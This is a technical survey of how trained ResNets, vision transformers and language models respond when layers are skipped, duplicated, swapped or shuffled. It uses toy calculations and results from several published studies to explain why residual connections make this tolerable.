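# Skipping and reordering layers in vision transformers, compared with ResNets and language models

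## What it means to skip, replace or reorder a layer

A deep neural network turns its input into an answer through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights of all the layers together, so each layer learns to work on the output of the one before it. When a layer is removed from a trained network, or two layers run in the wrong order, a network built as a plain chain breaks down, but one with skip connections often keeps working. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Skip connections became widely used through residual networks (ResNets), which process images with convolutions, small filters that slide across the picture. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, later adopted them too. A vision transformer is a transformer that processes images.

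Researchers skip, replace or reorder the layers of trained networks partly to find layers they can remove to save computing time, and partly to learn how the work is divided among the layers. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) found that language models lose little performance when their middle layers are changed, but much more when the first or last few are. Whether vision transformers share this pattern is harder to say, because the experiments changed the layers in different ways and used different measures of performance.

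### The block and its skip connections

A transformer works on a list of vectors, the tokens, and passes them through a stack of blocks that share one design and differ only in their weights. The literature also calls a block a layer. Each block has two sublayers. Self-attention lets each token collect information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network, then transforms every token on its own. For tokens x entering a block, the update is

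a = x + Attn(LN(x))

output = a + MLP(LN(a))

where LN, layer normalization, brings each vector to a standard scale before a sublayer reads it. These two lines describe the original vision transformer. They also describe the language models GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which *Beyond Importance* (2026) treats as one design up to the choice of normalization.

Because of the plus signs, a block never overwrites a token. It adds something to a running vector, the residual stream, and later sublayers read the sum of everything written so far. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, express deletion by putting a switch, 0 or 1, in front of each sublayer:

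a = x + m₁ · Attn(LN(x))

output = a + m₂ · MLP(LN(a))

Setting m₁ = 0 removes the attention sublayer, so the MLP takes x as its input. If both switches are 0, the block outputs x, so the next block receives the same input as the deleted block.

Matching shapes only partly explain why this can work. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, built a version of VGG, an image network without skip connections, with 128 channels in every layer, so that any layer could be removed and the remaining shapes would still match. Deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. The output of three such layers is f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), and without f₂ the third layer receives f₁(x), a kind of input it never received in training. With skip connections, the third layer receives a sum, x plus what the first two layers added. Deleting a layer removes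 its term from the sum and changes the later terms that depended on it. A block may still be indispensable if it adds a large term or one that all later blocks depend on.

The width of the stream must also stay the same from block to block, as it does throughout the original vision transformer. ResNets reduce the image resolution at a few points, as does SwinV2, a vision transformer that works in stages. Veit and colleagues therefore left the downsampling modules out of their reordering test, and Viespoli and Nanni never removed SwinV2's patch-merging layers.

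### From image to label

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the vision transformer (ViT), which treats square patches of an image as a language model treats words. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 × 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a patch token, a vector of the model's fixed width, which is 768 in ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large and 1,280 in ViT-Huge. The model places one more learned vector, the class token (CLS), before the patch tokens. The class token does not correspond to any part of the image. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each of the 197 tokens, because attention by itself does not account for a patch's position.

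The tokens pass through 12 blocks in ViT-Base, 24 in ViT-Large and 32 in ViT-Huge. In each block's attention sublayer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the second token's value contributes to the first token's output. Several of these attention operations run in parallel. After the last block, the model normalizes the class token and passes it to the classification head, which in a fine-tuned model is a single linear layer that produces one score per class. The model predicts the class with the highest score.

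The classification head receives only the class token, so anything the last block writes into the patch tokens is lost. A patch's content affects the output only if the class token has taken it in through attention before the head. In trained models, the last blocks work mainly on the class token. Some later models, including DINOv3, add register tokens. Like the class token, these don't represent a patch, but the classifier doesn't use them.

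A GPT-style language model has the same kind of blocks as a ViT but a different task. It predicts the next token at every position in the text, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The stream at each position starts as the current token and has to end as a prediction of the next, so the last block's output matters at every position. A ViT trained on labels has one target per image and none for individual patches. This difference is a reason to doubt that similar blocks must produce a similar depth profile.

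### The four interventions on a single number

A whole block computes x + f(x), where f(x) is everything its two sublayers add. For example, suppose the stream is a single number, x = 1, and two blocks have f₁(x) = 0.2x and f₂(x) = 0.1x². The first block turns 1 into 1.2. The second adds 0.1 × 1.2² = 0.144, so the intact model outputs 1.344.

Skipping a block means leaving it out at test time. Replacing a block means putting a copy of another block in its place, so that the other block runs twice. An exchange swaps the positions of two blocks, and both still run once. A shuffle runs a set of blocks in random order.

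| Intervention | What runs | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₁, f₂ | 1.344 | 0 |
| Skip block 1 | f₂ | 1.1 | −0.244 |
| Skip block 2 | f₁ | 1.2 | −0.144 |
| Replace block 2 with block 1 | f₁, f₁ | 1.44 | +0.096 |
| Replace block 1 with block 2 | f₂, f₂ | 1.221 | −0.123 |
| Exchange the blocks | f₂, f₁ | 1.32 | −0.024 |
| Shuffle the blocks | either order | 1.344 or 1.32 | 0 or −0.024 |

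Published experiments use these words for changes of very different sizes. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) replaced one layer of a language model with another. Sun and colleagues replaced all the middle layers with copies of the network's centre layer, a much harsher test. Shuffles also vary, because a random order may be close to the trained one or far from it. Veit and colleagues therefore plotted error against the Kendall tau coefficient, which compares two orders pair by pair. It is 1 when every pair of blocks keeps its trained order, −1 when the whole sequence is reversed, and 0 on average for a random order.

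### Why an exchange can cost so little

The small change in the exchange row follows from the algebra. In the trained order the output is x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x)). If f₁(x) is small, the last term is approximately f₂ + f₂′f₁, where the prime marks a derivative and all functions take the value x. The exchanged order gives the same expression with the indices reversed. Subtracting one from the other leaves

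intact − exchanged ≈ f₂′f₁ − f₁′f₂

At x = 1 this is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The exact difference is 0.024, and the remaining 0.004 comes from the curvature of f₂. The contributions f₁ and f₂ cancel, leaving only the effect of each block on the other's input. In a real network, f is a vector and f′ is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Garcia gives the same formula in that form. For replacement, the leading error is f₁ − f₂, which is not multiplied by a derivative that could make it smaller.

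Two blocks can commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, without being redundant. Suppose two residual blocks add 0.2x and 0.5x to their input x. Starting from x = 1, the output is 1.8 in either order, but skipping a block gives 1.5 or 1.2, and replacing one with a copy of the other gives 1.44 or 2.25. According to Garcia, the difference between the two orders can be small because the derivatives are small, because the two blocks compute nearly the same thing, or because two large cross-terms cancel. Small derivatives cannot be the whole explanation, since Garcia found that only one of GPT-2-Medium's 24 layers had a Jacobian norm that stayed below 1 on every input tested. If a network still works after its blocks are swapped, that is therefore only weak evidence that any of them could be removed.

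To the same order of approximation, the error of a shuffle is the sum of these differences over all pairs of blocks that now run in the opposite order. Exchanging two neighbouring blocks reverses one pair. Exchanging blocks 3 and 9 reverses eleven, because each of them also switches order with the five blocks between them. A random order of all 12 blocks of ViT-Base reverses 33 of the 66 pairs on average, and the approximation is doubtful for a change that large. A network may well still work after any single exchange of neighbours but fail after a full shuffle.

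*Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) measures order sensitivity directly by running two modules on the same input in both orders and taking the norm of the difference between the results. This gives the difference in the residual stream right after the two modules, which later blocks may enlarge or reduce before it reaches the output.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Changing the same number of blocks can do very different amounts of damage in models of different depths. Four blocks are a third of ViT-Base but a tenth of DINOv2-Giant, which has 40. The method of choosing the blocks also matters. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues chose the blocks to delete at random, 25 times for each number of deletions. Viespoli and Nanni removed the blocks whose output most resembled their input,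 aiming to do the least harm. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025), Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues altered runs of consecutive layers.

Studies also differ in whether they alter the first and last layers. Sun and colleagues kept both in place when they shuffled the middle of a language model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues exempted only the first block when they deleted several from a model. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2024), in *LayerShuffle*, shuffled every block of a vision transformer, including the first and last. If the first and last layers are fragile, a test that includes them may reveal little about the middle.

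A frozen head, left as it was trained, tests whether the original decision rule still works on the altered network's features, while a refitted head, trained anew on those features, tests whether they still contain the information needed to classify. Suppose the toy network's head assigns outputs above 1.25 to class A and those below to class B. If a skip lowers the output to 1.1 or 1.2, the label changes, but a refitted head could recover it by moving the threshold, provided the altered network still separates the two classes. Viespoli and Nanni ran both tests on ViT-Base, DINOv2 and SwinV2. They tested DINOv3 only with a refitted head because its checkpoint had no head to freeze. They tested DeiT-Base, which shares ViT-Base's design but not its training recipe, only with its original head. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the standard evaluation of the language model BERT includes fine-tuning,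 so the model itself can adapt to its new arrangement.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model gives the correct class the highest score. Random guessing would score 0.1% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10. Sun and colleagues rescaled their scores for Llama 2 so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the intact model. In their tests with refitted heads, Viespoli and Nanni divided the pruned model's accuracy by the intact model's, which doesn't adjust for guessing. On one of their datasets, which has three grades of breast cancer, the head on the intact DINOv2 predicted the same class for every image and scored 41.67%, so a pruned model that did the same would count as retaining 100% of the accuracy.

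Studies of language models often report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Lower is better. Calvo González and colleagues measured 6.2 for the intact Llama 2 7B, about what a model would score if it always spread its probability equally over six tokens, including the correct one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that the intact and altered models assign to each possible output, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It is zero when the two models agree completely. Garcia found that swapping layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B gave a divergence of 0.056, while replacing one with the other gave up to 0.334, depending on which layer was replaced.

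These measures differ in sensitivity. In the toy network with the threshold at 1.25, swapping the layers changes the output but not the label, so accuracy stays the same. Perplexity and KL divergence can reflect such changes in output. A vision model scored by accuracy can therefore look more tolerant than a language model scored by perplexity simply because the two are scored differently.

### Stochastic depth

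Some networks are trained with layers missing. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) switched off a random set of ResNet blocks for each small batch of training images and let the skip connections carry the signal past them. In their preferred version, the chance that a block stays on falls linearly with depth, so that block k of L runs with probability 1 − k/(2L). In a network of 54 blocks, about 40 run at a time. At test time every block runs, with its contribution multiplied by the probability that it was on during training. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that the technique also works on transformers, where it is also called LayerDrop.

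Networks trained this way tolerate skipped layers better, according to *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025). The straight-line rule may also affect how this tolerance varies with depth. In a 54-block network, training skips the last block half of the time and the first block less than 1% of the time, which could be enough to make the network tolerate the loss of late blocks better than early ones. Veit and colleagues trained their ResNets without stochastic depth, so it can't explain the tolerance they measured.

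## Deleting and reordering layers in ResNets

Most later work on skipping and reordering layers builds on experiments by Veit and colleagues. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. A ResNet block is a short run of convolutions with a skip connection around it. The CIFAR-10 network has 54 blocks of two convolutions each, and the ImageNet network has 66 blocks of three. The remaining two layers in each network are an initial convolution and a final classifier. As a control, Veit and colleagues used a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections. They altered each network only after training and tested it without further adjustment.

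The 54 blocks form three stages of 18, a layout that *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) describes in detail. All blocks in a stage work on feature maps of the same size: 32 × 32 positions with 16 channels in the first stage, 16 × 16 with 32 in the second, and 8 × 8 with 64 in the third. The network downsamples at the two boundaries between stages, so the skip connections there can't pass their input on unchanged. Each one uses a small learned convolution, called the projection, to convert the input to the new shape.

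### The three tests

In the first test, Veit and colleagues deleted one block at a time. For a downsampling block, they kept the projection and removed only the residual branch, the part that computes f(x). VGG's error rose to about 90%, which is chance level. In the ResNet, which has 54 blocks, only deleting a downsampling block raised the error noticeably, and the rise was modest. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, but deleting downsampling blocks had a larger effect.

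In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran a related test. They reset one block at a time to its random starting weights, leaving out the first block of each stage, and averaged the resulting errors. In a 152-layer ResNet, the error rose from 8.54% to 8.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.74% to 32.42% on ImageNet. It rose more in a 50-layer ResNet, from 8.40% to 9.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.74% to 38.54% on ImageNet. When they instead removed all these blocks before training, keeping only the first block of each stage, the smaller network still reached 9.23% error on CIFAR-10, but 41.50% on ImageNet. Some of the tolerance on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from using a much larger network than the task needs.

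In their second test, Veit and colleagues deleted several randomly chosen blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted, from 6.10% in the intact network to around 20% with ten blocks gone. They describe the loss up to that point as slight, although the error had roughly tripled. Performance dropped severely with twenty blocks gone. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that blocks they could reset one at a time generally could not all be reset together.

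In the third test, Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks with matching shapes, leaving the downsampling blocks in place. The error again rose smoothly as Kendall's tau fell. Blocks could move only within their own stage, so the test covered only moderate disorder. Of the 1,431 pairs of blocks in a 54-block network, only 425 lie within one stage and include no downsampling block. Even a random order within every stage would reverse about 212 pairs on average, leaving Kendall's tau for the whole network near 0.70. The test therefore doesn't show how putting all 54 blocks in random order would affect the error.

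A small effect on accuracy also doesn't mean that the order is arbitrary. Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, reconstructed a residual network of 48 fully connected blocks from its shuffled parts. Park sorted the blocks by the size of their contribution to the raw input, then swapped neighbours whenever a swap brought the output closer to the original network's predictions. This recovered the original order after 122 swaps. Swapping neighbours changes the output only slightly, but in Park's network that change was enough to guide the search.

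### Why downsampling blocks cost more

When an ordinary block is deleted, the next block still receives its usual input, minus what the deleted block would have added. A downsampling block also changes the representation's shape, and training fits its projection and residual branch together so that their sum works as input to the next block. Without the branch, the rest of the stage has only the projection's output to work with, because no earlier block has added anything in the new shape. Veit and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits several other results.

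In *Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs*, Veit and Belongie (2017) trained ResNets in which each block has a gate that turns it on or off for each image. A penalty in training pushed every block towards a target rate of use. On ImageNet, the downsampling blocks and the last blocks ran for every image despite the penalty. Because these networks learned to skip blocks, they don't directly show what an ordinary ResNet tolerates, but they do show which blocks remained worth running under the penalty. In the plain ResNets of Veit and colleagues, by contrast, deleting the last block had no noticeable effect.

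Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on four kinds of ResNet. In the 110-layer network and a wide ResNet, both with projections between stages, no deletion had a drastic effect. The other two had no convolutions on the main path after the first layer. One kept the same resolution and number of channels through all ten blocks, and the other reduced the resolution by averaging neighbouring positions. In both, deleting any of the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most later blocks had little effect. The early blocks also made much larger changes, adding vectors up to twice as long as their input. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that the early blocks take the place of the missing convolutions.

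Which blocks of a ResNet are most sensitive to deletion therefore depends on where the architecture allows the representation to change. In the 110-layer network, the most sensitive blocks are the 19th and 37th, well inside the network, so its middle blocks do not all tolerate deletion. In the ten-block network, which has a constant shape, the early blocks are the sensitive ones. That pattern is closer to the original vision transformer's than to that of the staged SwinV2.

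### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explain the tolerance by treating a ResNet as a collection of many shallower networks. Two blocks produce

x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

If f₂ is linear, f₂(x + f₁(x)) splits into f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)). The output is then the sum of x, f₁(x), f₂(x) and f₂(f₁(x)), where each term is a path that enters or bypasses each of the two blocks. Every further block doubles the number of paths, because each existing path can either enter or bypass it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. A ResNet with 54 blocks has about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths, while VGG has one.

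Deleting a block removes every path that passes through it, which is half of all paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or one in 1,024. The paper's figure of roughly one in a million is a mistake; it would be correct for twenty deletions. Veit and colleagues compare the network to an ensemble, a group of models whose combined predictions gradually become less accurate as models are removed. In their view, the paths do not depend strongly on one another, even though they are trained together.

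The derivation assumes linear blocks, but real blocks are nonlinear. In the toy network with f₁(x) = 0.2x and f₂(x) = 0.1x², the four paths contribute 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.004 at x = 1. These add up to 1.304, but the network outputs 1.344. The network squares the sum of x and f₁(x) when it applies f₂, which adds a cross-term of 0.04 that belongs to neither path. NeurIPS (2016), which accepted the paper, published the reviewers' reports, and one reviewer raised this objection. Another complained that the paper never defines an ensemble.

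Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, give a version that holds for smooth nonlinear blocks. Up to second order, it is the same approximation that explains why exchanging blocks does little damage, extended to any number of blocks. The output is approximately x, plus each block's fᵢ(x), plus a term fⱼ′(x)fᵢ(x) for each pair of blocks. In the toy network this gives 1 + 0.3 + 0.04 = 1.34, close to the true output. Dherin and Munn regard their formula as confirming the ensemble view, though they note that the members share parameters, unlike those of an ordinary ensemble.

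In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how independently the blocks of trained ImageNet networks act. They ran ResNet-18 with all 256 on/off combinations of its eight blocks, and ResNet-34 with all 65,536 combinations of its sixteen. When they averaged the outputs of all the ResNet-18 combinations, the predicted class matched the full network's for only 0.6% of images. That alone doesn't refute the path account, because the average would differ from the full network's output even if the network were linear. The combination with blocks 1 and 2 switched on includes the path through block 1 alone, so the average counts some paths far more often than others.

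Their second analysis corrects for this. For each set of blocks, Yan and colleagues subtracted what its smaller subsets already explained, leaving the effect that appears only when all those blocks are on together. In a linear network, this remainder is the contribution of the path through those blocks. They squared the remainders and added them up separately for each set size. The totals peaked at five blocks in ResNet-18 and ten in ResNet-34. If all the remainders were equally large, the peaks would fall at four and eight, because there are more sets of those sizes than of any other. The blocks' joint effects are therefore substantial, and the networks' outputs are not mainly sums of short, separate contributions. However, both networks are much shallower than the one Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from, so each block may matter more.

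### Which paths carry the gradient

The path count is exact for the gradient, the signal passed backwards through the network during training to adjust the weights. Each block multiplies the gradient by I + J, where the identity matrix I comes from the skip connection and J is the Jacobian of the layers it skips. Multiplying out the product of these factors gives exactly one term for each path. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) proves this in a general form that also covers learned skip connections.

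A path's length is the number of blocks it enters, from none to all 54. The lengths follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 27, and more than 95% of paths enter between 19 and 35 blocks. To find out which lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues ran images forward through the whole trained network and then sent the gradient back along one random path at a time, taking 1,000 measurements for each length. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After multiplying its average size by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. This calculation adds up sizes and ignores directions, so it can't show how much the gradients from different paths cancel out.

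They use this result to explain why the network survives deletions. After d of n blocks are deleted, the share of paths of length x that remains is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For the 54-block network the formula gives these shares:

| Blocks on the path | 1 deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 81% | 10% | 0.5% |
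| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% | almost none |

Deletion mostly removes long paths. Veit and colleagues argue that many of the paths that matter survive ten deletions, which would explain the moderate error at ten and the severe loss at twenty. The table supports this for the shortest paths, but only a tenth of the ten-block paths remain after ten deletions. The argument also assumes that the trained network relies on the paths that had the most gradient during training. The large joint effects that Yan and colleagues measured give some reason to doubt this assumption.

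To check whether long paths are needed, Veit and colleagues trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images. Path lengths then centred on 11.5, and none exceeded 23. This network reached 5.96% error, not significantly different from the 6.10% of the network trained with all blocks active. However, the procedure is a form of stochastic depth, which can itself improve accuracy. In figures that Veit and Belongie compiled, stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 6.61% to 5.25%. A similar benefit could have hidden a loss from giving up the long paths.

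*The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) also supports the importance of short paths in training. It weights each path by its gradient and finds that shorter ones tend to dominate in networks with shortcuts. But Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, argue from a simplified mathematical model that the balance shifts from shallow to deeper paths during training.

### Refining one estimate

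*Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) explains the same experiments without appealing to an ensemble. In this account, the first block of a stage roughly estimates a set of features, and the later blocks in that stage refine the estimate. A channel that represents a certain shape after the first block still represents that shape after the last block, but more accurately. The network moves to a new level of representation at the projection between two stages.

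In their notation, feature i has the value aᵢᵏ after block k and approaches a final value Aᵢ. They require that aᵢᵏ − Aᵢ average zero over the data, so that every block's estimate is unbiased. Subtracting the conditions for consecutive blocks shows that each block's contribution must also average zero. Greff and colleagues checked the condition on 5,000 ImageNet images in a trained 50-layer ResNet. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block, but the fourth stage underestimated the final values. The shrinking spread is weak evidence for refinement, since a running sum usually gets closer to its end point as fewer steps remain, whatever those steps do.

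Jastrzębski and colleagues ran a more direct test. If a block refines the representation, its contribution should point in a direction that lowers the loss, the error measure that training minimizes. This held for all blocks, most clearly the later ones. When they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose gradually with each block. They also ran the last block of the 110-layer network 20 extra times. This made the values in the network explode unless the block's output was scaled down. With scaling, accuracy on about 51 borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. A block that had built a new level of representation would be unlikely to help when applied again to its own output.

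### What the experiments can tell apart

The two accounts differ over which blocks should matter when only one is deleted. Every block lies on exactly half of all paths, so path counting alone gives no reason for one deletion to do more damage than another. If the blocks of a stage refine one estimate, deleting a later block should make the estimate only a little worse, while deleting the block that starts the stage should do more damage. The peaks in error at the downsampling blocks fit the refinement account better. The path account could explain them if some paths carry more weight than others, but the path count doesn't determine those weights.

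Both accounts fit the gradual rise in error with many deletions, and both fit the reordering result. Swapping two neighbouring blocks affects only the paths that pass through both. These make up a quarter of all paths, but only about 3% of the paths that pass through ten blocks, so a network that relies on short paths should lose little accuracy. Under the refinement account the loss should also be small, because all blocks in a stage read and write the same features. Veit and colleagues describe their shuffle as moving high-level transformations ahead of low-level ones, but Greff and colleagues point out that it only moved blocks within a stage, and on their account all blocks in a stage work at the same level.

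A simpler explanation may account for most of both results. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suggested that deletions do little damage because each block's contribution is small compared with the total. The reviewer added that an ensemble whose members all vote the same way would also keep working after losing some of them, so tolerating deletions doesn't show that the members are independent. Small contributions also help limit the damage from reordering.

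*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) gives one reason why each block's contribution might be small. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a block's residual branch, while the sum on the skip path grows with each block. At the start of training, block k therefore supplies only about 1/(k + 1) of the variance of its own output, which is half for the first block and 2% for the fiftieth. Training can change these proportions. Batch normalization can't be the only cause of the tolerance, because Zhang and colleagues found many blocks they could reset in networks trained without it.

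Moving a block from one stage to another would distinguish the accounts more clearly. If the stages work at different levels of representation, this should do much more damage than moving a block the same distance within a stage. The test is impossible in a standard ResNet without adding layers, because the shapes differ between stages. In the original vision transformer, any block can take any other's place, but no change of shape marks where one level might end and the next begin, so researchers have to look for phases in the representations themselves.

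## Skipping and reordering layers in language models

Every block of a language model reads and writes vectors of the same width, so any block can run at any depth, unlike the blocks of a staged ResNet. Researchers have therefore been able to delete, swap, copy and shuffle layers in models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. Their papers number the layers from 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

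### One layer at a time

In 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* applied the single-layer deletion test that Veit and colleagues had run on ResNets to language models. It reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. The paper likens this to a specially important first layer in ResNets, although the blocks that stood out for Veit and colleagues were the ones that downsample.

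Lad, Lee and colleagues ran a much larger study in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), extended in a 2025 revision. It covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2. In the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, they deleted each layer in turn and swapped each pair of adjacent layers, without retraining. They then compared the altered models' predictions with the originals' on a million tokens of text. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, measured here as the share of positions where both versions ranked the same token first. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in every model. The altered model then spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong token.

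In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one of them. Swapping the last two layers was as catastrophic as disturbing the first layer in some models, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Sun and colleagues skipped single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in Llama2-7B, and found the first and last few layers much more sensitive than the rest. It is therefore well established that language models are sensitive to changes in their first layers, but how sensitive they are to changes in their last layers depends on the model.

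Garcia gives exact costs for some single deletions, as increases in perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Layers | Increase in perplexity after deleting one layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | 0–23 | layer 5: 5.1%; layer 13: 6.5%; layer 15: 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–31 | layer 2: 24.1%; layer 3: 20.2%; layer 11: 9.2%; layer 25: 9.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0–35 | layer 1: 23.0%; layer 6: 73.9%; layer 7: 9.6%; layer 10: 6.6%; layer 17: 2.5%; layer 32: 11.2% |

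Most of these figures suggest that middle layers tolerate deletion, but layer 6 of Qwen3-8B is an exception. Deleting it hurt performance three times as much as deleting layer 1, and almost eight times as much as deleting layer 7. Evidently, a single layer several layers into the network can have a role that the other layers can't fill, and an average over "middle layers" would hide this.

The increases in perplexity from deleting individual layers also don't simply add up. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2-Medium together raised perplexity by 22.3%, while the increases from deleting each one separately sum to 17%. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layers 1 and 2 raised perplexity by 423%, but deleting layer 3 as well reduced the increase to 112%, apparently because layer 3 made predictions worse without its usual input.

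### Changing the whole middle

Sun and colleagues then changed many layers at once in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers and generates text, and BERT-Large, which has 24 and reads text in both directions. They always left the same number of layers unchanged at each end and altered all the layers in between. Altering more layers left fewer unchanged at the ends, so the most severe settings also test layers outside the middle.

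They tried six ways of running the altered stretch. On average over the benchmarks, the order from most to least damaging was:

| Variant | What runs in place of the middle layers |
|---|---|
| Copy | The centre layer, repeated once for each middle layer |
| Skip | Nothing |
| Parallel | All middle layers on the same input, with their outputs averaged |
| Reverse | The middle layers, last to first |
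| Shuffle | The middle layers in random order, averaged over ten orders |
| Looped parallel | The parallel step, three times in a row |

In every variant except copying, performance fell gradually as the altered stretch of layers grew. Running layers in the wrong order did less damage than skipping them, so the layers still contribute something useful when they receive unfamiliar input. The gap between reversing and shuffling fits the pairwise account of order, because a shuffle reverses only half as many pairs of layers on average.

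Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. This rules out the simplest explanation of why the model tolerates changes to its middle layers, that they all do the same thing. A rough calculation shows how repeating a layer can be worse than skipping layers. Suppose eleven middle layers each add a vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. Skipping them causes an error of length √11, or about 3.3. If the centre layer instead runs eleven times and adds the same vector each time, the result contains ten extra copies of that vector and lacks the ten other vectors, an error of length √110, or about 10.5. In Llama2-7B, the hidden states drifted apart as the centre layer repeated, and their variance grew sharply in the last two layers. After skipping, the states kept roughly the same pattern of similarity as in the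 intact model.

Averaging the outputs of M parallel layers gives their input x plus the average of their contributions, so a single pass adds only 1/M of what the layers would add in total. Repeating the step makes up for this. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as one would expect if repetition mainly restores the size of the contribution. They suggest another reason, that some layers contribute only after others have prepared their input, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

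Under most variants, scores fell fastest on GSM8K (maths word problems) and ARC (science exam questions). They fell more slowly on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense. On one GSM8K problem, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up the right calculations for the price of three sets of clothes but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 3 × $16.50 as $50.50 and 3 × $42 as $142.

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks about meaning do. Part of the difference may come from the form of the test, since a maths answer has to be exactly right and one wrong digit makes every later step wrong. Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B support this. With one layer deleted, the model kept about 96% of its accuracy on HellaSwag and the easier ARC questions, which are multiple choice, but only 75% on LAMBADA, where it has to produce the exact last word of a passage.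 But Llama2-7B's steep fall on ARC doesn't fit this explanation.

These results hold for some other models. When Sun and colleagues skipped the same fraction of layers in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, performance fell in much the same way. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B lost more performance, especially when layers were reordered. Fine-tuning Llama2-7B on ARC after skipping layers improved performance when less than 30% of them were missing and reduced it beyond that. Because fine-tuning could have helped BERT adapt, Sun and colleagues repeated its tests with the model frozen and only the head refitted. In these tests, looped parallel layers sometimes outperformed the intact network.

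### Phases and proposed stages

If the middle layers can process one another's inputs, their representations should be similar. Sun and colleagues checked this by measuring the cosine similarity between hidden states at different depths, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. In Llama2-13B they found four or five phases: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a long middle, and the last one or two layers. In Llama2-7B, the boundaries matched the depths at which skipping layers began to hurt performance substantially. Similar hidden states don't mean that the layers compute the same thing, since replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them fails. The middle layers appear to share a format for their inputs and outputs but perform different computations.

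Lad and colleagues found phases with a different measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs relative to one another. They propose that a language model works in four stages:

1. In *detokenization*, early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers falls mostly on nearby tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 carries information from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece.
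2. In *feature engineering*, the model builds up meaning. Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then declined.
3. In *prediction ensembling*, from about the midpoint, the model turns these features into guesses about the next token. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common, and the distribution that Lad and colleagues read out of the residual stream narrows.
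4. In *residual sharpening*, the last layers remove unlikely candidates. Neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens come to outnumber those that raise it, and the MLPs make their largest contributions.

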